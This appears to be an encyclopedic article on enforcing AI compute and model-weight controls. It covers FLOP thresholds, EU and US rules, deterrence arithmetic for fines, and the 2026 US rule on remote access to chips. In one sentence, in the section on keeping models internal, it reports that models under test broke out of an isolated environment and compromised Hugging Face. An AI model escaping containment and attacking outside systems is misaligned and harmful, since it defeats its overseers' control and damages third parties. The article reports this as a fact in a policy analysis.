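# Enforcing AI compute and model-weight controls when developers relocate training or withhold weights

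## What the controls cover and how a developer can act without permission

Compute and model-weight controls are laws that govern advanced artificial intelligence by regulating the computation used to train a model and the weights that training produces. The computation is on a scale that only large data centres can supply. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who holds the file can run the model. States regulate computation and weights because officials can count and locate them, which nobody can do with the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

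Most of these laws depend on developers coming forward to apply for a permit, send a notice, or let officials examine the model. The authority then decides what to do next. But a developer can instead move the work to a country with different rules, or stay at home and refuse to hand anything over. Enforcement then depends on the authority's ability to find the developer, establish jurisdiction over it, and make it pay or stop.

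### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers in a fixed arrangement. In a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust the numbers step by step to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the model's weights. A training run needs a building full of chips, but the weights can be sent across a border as easily as any other file.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it as the total number of operations over the whole training process and warn against confusing it with the speed of the machine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and operations per second to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip rated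 at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or about 1,000 of them a year, and a run of 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real runs need more chips, since chips rarely hold their rated speed.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Companies above it had to tell the government about current or planned training and report how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature passed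 SB 1047, which had its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

There is no agreed way to count training compute. The EU counts synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning as well as the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and other companies may repeat it many times on the same model. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, would after such improvements perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

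The controls regulate compute, even though the underlying concern is capability, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before a run starts. The estimate comes from the number of chips and weeks the developer has booked, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or the data. The obvious way to evade the controls is to use less compute, but this generally produces a weaker model, which is partly what the regulator wants. Large runs are also too expensive for universities and small firms, so the controls don't affect them.

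Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could get the performance of a 10^26 FLOP run from about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that newer models owe more of their ability to computation at the time of use and to data generated by other models. Both groups of researchers still defend thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right conclusion to draw from these findings.

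Erben and colleagues also distinguish between checking whether a declared run was as large as the developer claims and checking that there was no undeclared run. For a developer who wants to avoid the law, this distinction matters more than the previous one. The verification methods they discuss include protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. An authority can monitor clusters only where it has some power over the people who run them.

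### Permission, notice and access

People often use "regulation of training" to cover three different duties, which a developer that stays silent breaches at different times. A duty to obtain authorisation makes an act unlawful until an authority permits it, so the breach begins when the training run does. A duty to report lets the developer act provided it tells the authority, so the breach begins when the reporting deadline passes. A duty to give access requires the developer to open its records, systems or weights to officials when they ask. There may be no breach of that duty until a request arrives, and an authority will not request access to a model it has never heard of.

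As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a general licence to start a training run. The EU requires developers to notify, assess and give access. In the US, Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for showing frontier models to the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as voluntary. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

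It is less certain whether other countries require training licences, since there seems to be no published country-by-country survey. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would use training compute to help identify "critical AI" and subject it to heightened safety and security duties. Those duties would not amount to a licensing requirement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a licence requirement in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but accounts differ on whether developers would need approval to work on advanced AI or only to deploy it. According to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written rules, after which developers would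 need approval before deploying a system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all. On either account, training during the pause would be unlawful. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

The closest rule now in force to a training licence is an export control. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency says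 it aims to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models. Unlike a training licence, the rule applies to those who supply or hold the chips rather than to the developer as such, and it is based on the capacity of the machines a customer can use rather than the FLOP in any particular run. A Californian company therefore needs no such licence to train a far larger model for itself in Texas.

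A government can still stop a developer when there is no licence. CNA reports that in June 2026 Washington forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### Relocation, withholding and the model that stays inside

Unilateral relocation means moving training, weights, staff or the corporate seat to another jurisdiction without permission from the authority that claims control. The clearest example is Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia. In the mid-2020s these companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that they nevertheless appeared able to rent time on the same chips in a neighbouring country. US officials now maintain that supplying chips for this purpose has been unlawful since 2023. Relocation often leads to disputes like this over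 whether the developer broke the rules.

Withholding means refusing an authority the weights, model access or information to which the law entitles it. For example, S. 2938, a pending US Senate bill, would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to give the Department of Energy whatever it requested for a testing programme, including code, training data and weights, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. If the department requested all three and a developer sent the code and data but kept the weights on its own servers, the department could not run the model, even though the developer had not moved anything or hidden its identity.

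A developer can also avoid duties triggered by a sale or public launch by never releasing its model and instead using it for its own research or to write its own software. However, release is a poor marker of danger. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models still under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

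Whether a developer can lawfully keep a model internal depends on what triggers its legal duties. In the EU, the trigger is mostly placing the model on the market. Recital 97 of the AI Act (in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model, so a developer still at the research stage can reasonably argue that it has no duties. The argument could fail, because under the same recital models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act's operative articles determine how far EU duties bind a provider that trains abroad or refuses access.

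Under other rules, the same conduct would be a breach. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to sell anything. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" a superintelligent system, according to the summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, so it would cover systems that are never released. S. 2938, according to its text at congress.wiki, bans deployment by developers who have not complied, and a purely internal model would not violate that ban. But a separate subsection, with the same penalty, requires developers to hand over materials. A covered developer could therefore break the law by refusing a request for the weights of a model that no customer had ever used.

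### What gives a state its claim

A state needs some basis for applying its law to a developer, and the oldest is territory. If the chips, staff or offices are inside the border, officials can enter the building, seize equipment and arrest people. Relocation weakens this basis more than any other. The Sanders bill, on Wilkins's account, would give the head of the new department complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. That power would be much weaker over a data centre in Malaysia than over one in Virginia, because American officials would need the Malaysian government's consent to enter.

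Controls based on market access still apply when a developer relocates training. The EU can impose obligations on a provider because it offers its model in Europe, wherever the model was trained, and S. 2938 would similarly tie its deployment ban to use in interstate or foreign commerce. These controls have little effect on a developer that gives up the market or keeps its model to itself.

A state can also base its controls on who owns a developer. The US chip rule depends on where a company is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by training through a subsidiary in Thailand. To escape such a rule, the developer has to change its owner or where it is based. Companies do try this. Manus, an AI company, moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities did not consider the matter settled.

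A state can claim jurisdiction over people because they use inputs that originated there, even if they may never have entered the state or sold anything in it. US export law follows American chips through later resales and changes of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new control has no *de minimis* level, so even a very small American share brings a foreign-made machine under it. Enforcement works through suppliers, who have a reason to question their customers because they want to keep buying chips. It fails if the developer can get good enough chips elsewhere. It also depends on what the supplier knew, although Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability.

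A rule can use several hooks at once, as the chip rule does with ownership and origin, and each added hook removes a way to avoid the rule. But a hook only establishes that the state may apply its law, and does not give the state control over the developer's money or weights.

### What the state can do about a breach

A lump-sum fine is a fixed amount, however long the breach lasts. A running penalty accrues for each day or other period until the developer complies. S. 2938 would set it at no less than $1 million a day. The two can look alike in a statute, but a developer that has paid a lump sum has no further financial reason to end the breach.

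A restorative order requires the developer to undo the act by reversing a sale, bringing the weights back, or deleting them. The Sanders bill comes close to this by providing for the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems. Deletion is harder to verify than the reversal of a share sale, because officials can never be quite sure they have found every copy.

Exclusion cuts the developer off from customers or from supplies. The deployment ban in S. 2938 would close a market to the developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens supplies by requiring data centres that already serve the listed companies to obtain a licence within 90 days or face "future export restrictions". The most severe form is what the Sanders bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, cancellation of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business.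 An American court can dissolve an American company but not one chartered in Singapore, though it may be able to shut down that company's American subsidiary.

The same bill would make individuals liable for up to 20 years in prison, and Wilkins reports ten-year bans from working in the industry. These are the harshest penalties proposed in Washington, but they exist only in a bill.

### When a lump sum deters

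A small model shows what a fixed fine can and cannot do. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking the rule, compared with what it would have earned by complying. Let F be the fine, and p the probability that the authority both imposes it and collects it. A developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk expects to come out ahead by G − pF. The fine deters it only if that figure is negative, that is, if

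pF > G.

If a developer would gain $100 million from a breach, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the probability of paying in full, p, were 1, because it would keep $99 million. The fine would in effect be a fee for permission, set at 1 per cent of the gain. A $600 million fine would make the breach unprofitable on average only if p exceeded one sixth, or about 17 per cent. At p = 0.1 the expected fine is $60 million, so the breach is still profitable, but at p = 0.25 it is $150 million, which exceeds the gain.

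A p of one sixth is harder to reach than it may sound, because p is the product of several probabilities. The authority has to learn of the run, prove who carried it out and how large it was, persuade a court that the law applies, and then collect the money. Suppose the court is certain to agree and each of the other steps, given the ones before it, has a 50% chance of success. Then p is one eighth, the $600 million fine no longer deters, and the legislature would need one above $800 million. Withholding lowers the chance of proof, while relocation lowers the chance that a court accepts jurisdiction and that anyone collects. Neither changes F, the number legislators argue about. Rules that restrain only a second proceeding don't raise p if no authority has opened a first.

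G, the gain from going ahead without permission, depends on what the authority would have decided. If it would have granted permission after six months, G is the value of a six-month head start, which may be large or very small. If it would have refused, G is the whole value of the model. A stricter licensing regime therefore needs larger fines to deter violations.

The model's omissions include reputation and personal risk, and both make the condition too pessimistic about deterrence. Customers and investors may leave a company that defies a regulator, even if it is never fined. A company can also treat a fine as a business cost, but it can't take on a prison sentence imposed on its chief executive, and engineers who face prison may refuse to start the training run.

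Delay, by contrast, weakens deterrence. The developer gains immediately but pays, if at all, only after years of investigation and appeal. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a $600 million penalty due in five years is worth about $373 million today, so the probability of a penalty needed to deter the developer rises from 17 per cent to 27 per cent.

Insolvency is worse because it caps F. A company with $80 million in assets cannot lose more than $80 million, whatever the statute provides, so no fine will outweigh a gain of $100 million even if collection is certain. Only assets that a court can reach count, and a developer that has moved its training, staff and corporate seat abroad may have left few of them behind.

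## Chinese developers training in Southeast Asia and the US remote-access rule of 2026

Chinese companies rented time in Southeast Asia on American chips they could not lawfully buy, which is probably the best-documented case of developers relocating their training. The US government responded in November 2026 with its remote-access rule. The rule mainly regulates chip suppliers and data centres, which may not serve these developers without a licence.

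### Renting chips abroad

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from foreign owners. That month the Wall Street Journal described how INF Tech, a much smaller company from Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Blackwell was then Nvidia's most advanced generation, and US rules kept it out of China.

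Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, operated on a larger scale. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US investigators also suspect it of sending chips on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

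Location tracking can reveal chip smuggling but not remote rental. Investigators can catch a smuggled chip by finding that it has moved from its declared location, and the US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments for that purpose. A tracker in a rented chip would show it in Malaysia, as declared in the paperwork.

### Why operators thought the rentals were lawful

Export controls were developed for things that cross borders. When a Malaysian company rents its chips to a customer in China, the chips don't move. The customer sends data and instructions and gets back results, eventually including the weights of a trained model.

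The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long accepted this reasoning. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

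BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November of that year, required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. ByteDance could therefore no longer get round the ban by buying chips through a Singapore subsidiary. It was much less clear whether the rule covered a Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre and then rented them to ByteDance. The National Law Review points out that the text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service.

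BIS had also given operators some reason to think that the chip rules did not cover renting. In the same document, it said it was worried about China's use of rented infrastructure and was still considering how to respond through regulation. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a lawyer's commentary from May 2025, interprets this as an acknowledgement that the rules did not yet cover it.

The Biden administration tried to regulate remote access to chips in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for them. The rule would have treated some cloud training for Chinese customers as an unlicensed export of the resulting model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A Mondaq commentary concluded that once BIS formally withdrew the rule, no US export control would restrict the rental of chips for AI development in China.

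The announcement even cast doubt on the 2023 control over sales, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of that control to another section of the regulations. BIS removed this doubt with guidance on 31 May 2026. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that the licence requirement still covered companies based in the listed countries, wherever they operated. But according to WilmerHale, the status of indirect access through third-country data centres remained unsettled until November.

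In January 2026, BIS eased exports of some older chips to China by allowing case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. However, it seemed to need no licence to rent H200s in Kuala Lumpur.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

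The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments on it, until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to supply an overseas data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran.

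TPP stands for total processing performance, and BIS uses it to rate chips. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group. By the National Law Review's figures, 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the threshold.

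These 758 chips have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Suppose that in a real training run they achieve 40 per cent of this, or 3 × 10^17. The time needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, would be

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.6 years.

A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take a little over a year. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both times, because the same chips could perform twice as many operations per second without any change in their TPP. A Chinese company that stays just under the American limit can therefore still train a model that reaches the EU's threshold, given enough time, but it cannot match a frontier run soon enough to be useful.

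INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about 82.8 million TPP at the B200's rating of 36,000 TPP each, almost seven times the threshold. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in eight weeks and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months.

The rule counts the capacity a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. As worded, a customer with 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one with 700 for five years does not. This threshold is easier to apply than one based on FLOP because an operator can count the chips assigned to a customer before training starts. The AI Diffusion Rule was looser and would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

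A developer might try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several buildings, so BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each (7.9 million TPP per site) are below the threshold separately but above it together. Splitting one large training run between them would require linking the sites, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A developer could still train two smaller models at two unconnected sites.

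Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the capacity it gives to different Chinese customers. Ten unrelated companies with 100 H100s each would have a combined 15.8 million TPP, although none could train anything large. If BIS counts them together, an ordinary cloud provider with many small Chinese customers needs a licence. If it doesn't, a developer has an incentive to rent through several seemingly unrelated companies.

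The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance, which runs TikTok, could use it to rent chips for choosing which video a user sees next. The customer may use the chips only for recommendations, not to train a chatbot, for example, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. But an operator that can count a customer's chips without seeing its data will have trouble confirming how the chips are used.

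The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, even though it is meant to limit Chinese access to computing power. Section 744.24 applies to exported hardware, and chips installed in Texas have not been exported, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

### What suppliers have to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which would normally give suppliers a reason not to ask, but BIS has tried to remove that reason. A supplier that claims ignorance must be able to show how the foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

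An operator therefore can't protect itself by withholding information. Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 1,000 H100s and declines to identify its main customer. The server company selling them must either get an answer that rules out a prohibited use or apply for a licence. If it ships the chips without doing either, it risks a penalty. The operator will probably not get the chips, even if BIS has never heard of the developer behind the order. BIS can also write to a company saying that certain shipments need a licence, after which the company can hardly claim that it didn't know.

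The checks extend beyond the data centre's own customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, access counts toward the threshold if a customer from an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a Chinese company, to take part in such training, or merely to provide models to a Chinese company. Taken literally, this covers a Singapore developer that trains its own model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells it to a bank in Shanghai. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect the customer relationships of those who finance or run overseas data centres.

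The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the required checks cover ownership and control more broadly. BIS says it asks about ownership to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may therefore be treating control as part of what makes a company an ultimate parent. If so, a developer that moved its head office to Singapore but was still controlled by the same people in Beijing would remain covered. If BIS applies the headquarters test strictly, the move might exempt the developer, provided it had no Chinese parent company.

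### Chips that are already installed

Section 744.24 can apply to a chip that never moves. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which already covered changes of use or user within a foreign country. If a Japanese operator imported 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, it would need a BIS licence to do so, even if it had no part in exporting the chips from the United States. Jones Day reports that suppliers must warn customers of this requirement when delivering chips without a licence.

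Operators that already served Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Filing an application by then is not enough. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule arrived. They may have gained little from doing so, because the rule does not exempt existing contracts.

It is uncertain what happens to an operator that ignores the deadline. If it began renting chips to ByteDance in 2025 and continues after 19 November 2026, neither the use nor the user changes, so it is hard to identify a transfer that lacked a licence. WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a licence would exempt the operator from. The rule also does not define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers the deadline, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million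 threshold.

The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS would deny the operator future chips rather than fine it over the ones it has. An operator that plans to expand, or to replace its chips when they become obsolete, has reason to fear this, but one that already has all the chips it wants could keep serving ByteDance for years.

### Pressure on the host countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users higher than normal there. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. In the five countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. An American cloud company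 in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, but it would still come under section 744.24 if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

Section 744.24 applies in every foreign country, so it would still apply if a developer moved to a country that is not on the list. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the list. The list matters more for its effect on governments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will consider the effectiveness of each country's own export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement, when deciding on licences. Malaysia can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips by policing its data centres.

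The Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider penalties against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The size of any penalties is unspecified for now, but a government that depends on exports to the United States would have to take the threat seriously, even though its own law doesn't prohibit renting computers to Chinese companies.

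BIS also needs these governments' help with inspections. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce Department agents and Singapore police jointly carried out on-site checks. Singapore and Malaysia have said they are investigating whether chips or servers routed through Malaysia were then sent elsewhere in violation of declarations or applicable rules. They might be less willing to help against rentals, which bring in investment and are not smuggling.

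### Who pays for a breach

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine per violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. The civil fine does not grow with each day a violation continues, but every unlicensed shipment can count as a separate violation.

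Exporters face the greatest legal exposure. In a settlement with BIS, the semiconductor-equipment maker Applied Materials (AMAT) agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for sending about $126 million of machines to a restricted Chinese company without a licence in 2021 and 2022. Applied Materials first sent the machines to its Korean affiliate for assembly, and they then went on to China. The settlement also required audits of the company's export compliance.

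Because the maximum fine rises with the price of the goods, it deters large and small deals equally well. If a sale is worth V and the seller keeps a share m of the price as profit, it gains mV and risks a fine of 2V. With a probability p of having to pay the maximum, the fine outweighs the profit when p × 2V > mV, that is, when

p > m/2.

To be deterred, a chipmaker that keeps half the sale price as profit must expect at least a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum penalty. For a distributor with a 10 per cent margin, a one-in-twenty chance is enough. These probabilities are modest, and American courts can reach American exporters' assets. But the Applied Materials case does not show that BIS could collect a penalty from a data-centre company in Jakarta.

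The operator is also liable. WilmerHale reads the licence requirement as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. But it is unclear how to calculate a fine of twice the transaction's value when an operator rents out chips it already owns. The fine may be small if the value is the rent for one contract, but it could ruin the company if the value is the price of the machines. Whatever the fine, BIS can temporarily ban exports to a foreign company or put it on the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from serving it without a licence. Losing its supply could be worse than a fine for a company that makes its money renting out American chips.

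The developer doesn't need a licence under section 744.24, because it neither ships nor holds the hardware. General provisions of the export regulations forbid anyone to cause or assist a violation, so a Chinese company that lied to an operator about its ownership could be liable. BIS would still have to prove this and find assets from which to collect a penalty. A developer that never concealed anything loses access to the chips but keeps any models it has already trained. The same rule also removed the US control on exporting model weights. The developer may also be added to the Entity List, which would cut off its access to other American goods and software.

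This arrangement relies on suppliers for much of the enforcement. They can act quickly, but they also have an interest in keeping the customers they police. BIS opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, which it could do without proving a breach to anyone. The official investigation, which the Justice Department has since taken over, was still open in November 2026. But Nvidia had earlier sold chips to Megaspeed, and it lobbied against limits on remote access. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

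American suppliers' leverage also depends on Chinese developers having no alternative supplier. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad, because foundries need a licence for certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. But it cannot stop factories in China from making chips, and as those factories improve, an American supplier's refusal will matter less.

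### Whether the ban dates from 2023

BIS says many of the earlier rentals were already illegal because the 2023 requirement for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country always included exports on that entity's behalf. According to BIS's reasoning, as quoted by Holland & Knight, this covers chips that a restricted company bought directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where that company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose this voluntarily.

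This reading covers some arrangements that section 744.24 would not, and vice versa. A data centre with 600 H100s provides only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but if ByteDance was its sole customer, exporting the chips needed a licence under the 2023 rule as BIS reads it. If a Chinese company rented 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, the 2023 rule would not apply because the company would be only a minority user, but its 63 million TPP would be far above the new threshold.

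BIS's interpretation has some merit. If a supplier delivers a building full of chips knowing that a single Chinese company will use all of them, it is natural to say that the chips are for that company. The 2009 advice does not rule this out, because it concerned the company that provides the computing, not the supplier that ships the machines to it.

The evidence from 2023 is harder for BIS to explain. If the new control already covered rentals, BIS had little reason to say in the same document that it was still considering a response to them. Nor does anything in the phrase "for an entity" indicate that the control covers a customer with 51 per cent of a data centre but not one with 49 per cent. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. They seem defensible for a data centre built for one Chinese tenant, but weak for an ordinary cloud provider whose largest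 customer happened to be Chinese.

A company facing a penalty for such a rental could quote BIS's own words to argue that it had no fair notice of the ban. The usual federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, so an exporter that shipped chips in December 2023 could still face a claim until December 2028. A company that reports itself now may get a lower penalty, but it would admit to a violation that a court might never have found.

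### Whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals

The new rule's legal basis is also disputed. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and WilmerHale doubts whether this extends to a foreign company providing computing power as a service. BIS can reply that section 744.24 regulates hardware according to its intended use, as export controls have long done. That reply is strongest when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre with Chinese customers, and weaker when a foreign operator signs a new rental contract for chips it already owns, because the change of use is then the only event BIS can call a transfer.

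BIS's past conduct also weakens its case here. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 Act to cover remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' internet or cloud access to items subject to the export rules. Since those rules also cover items inside the United States, the bill might allow BIS to reach the Chinese company that rents chips in Texas.

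BIS issued the new rule but announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The outside authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it, but BIS now has to enforce a policy it did not draft. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, does not mention any amendment.

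The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The act would give future controls a firmer legal basis. It would not help BIS much with rentals that began in 2023, and companies accused over those rentals would cite the new law as evidence that the old one did not cover them.

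## The US licence for exporting model weights, 2025 to 2026

Controls on chips come too late for a model that someone has already trained. From January 2025 to November 2026, US regulations also contained a licence requirement for model weights, the first in US export law, though BIS never enforced it. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. The rule added an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to the list of items BIS controls. (ECCN stands for export control classification number.)

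*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule and its reasons, treats weights as the part of a model most worth guarding. Developers often publish a model's design and code, and outsiders can sometimes reverse-engineer them, but producing new weights may be much harder. BIS also thought weights were riskier to export than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It saw some risk of theft even at a trusted company in an allied country, so it required a licence for every destination. It hoped that slowing the spread of weights would give officials time to understand each generation of models before its weights were stored around the world.

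The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

### Which weights needed a licence

The entry covered the weights of models whose training took 10^26 operations, the same threshold as President Biden's executive order. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total. BIS believed no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

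Published weights were exempt, so many open-weight models needed no licence. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model, measured by training operations, presumably because a foreign buyer denied the closed model could download the open one instead. For example, if the largest open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a developer could export a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 without a licence. Mondaq's description does not limit this exemption to American open models, so a Chinese company could have freed American developers to export closed models without a licence by publishing a more powerful open model.

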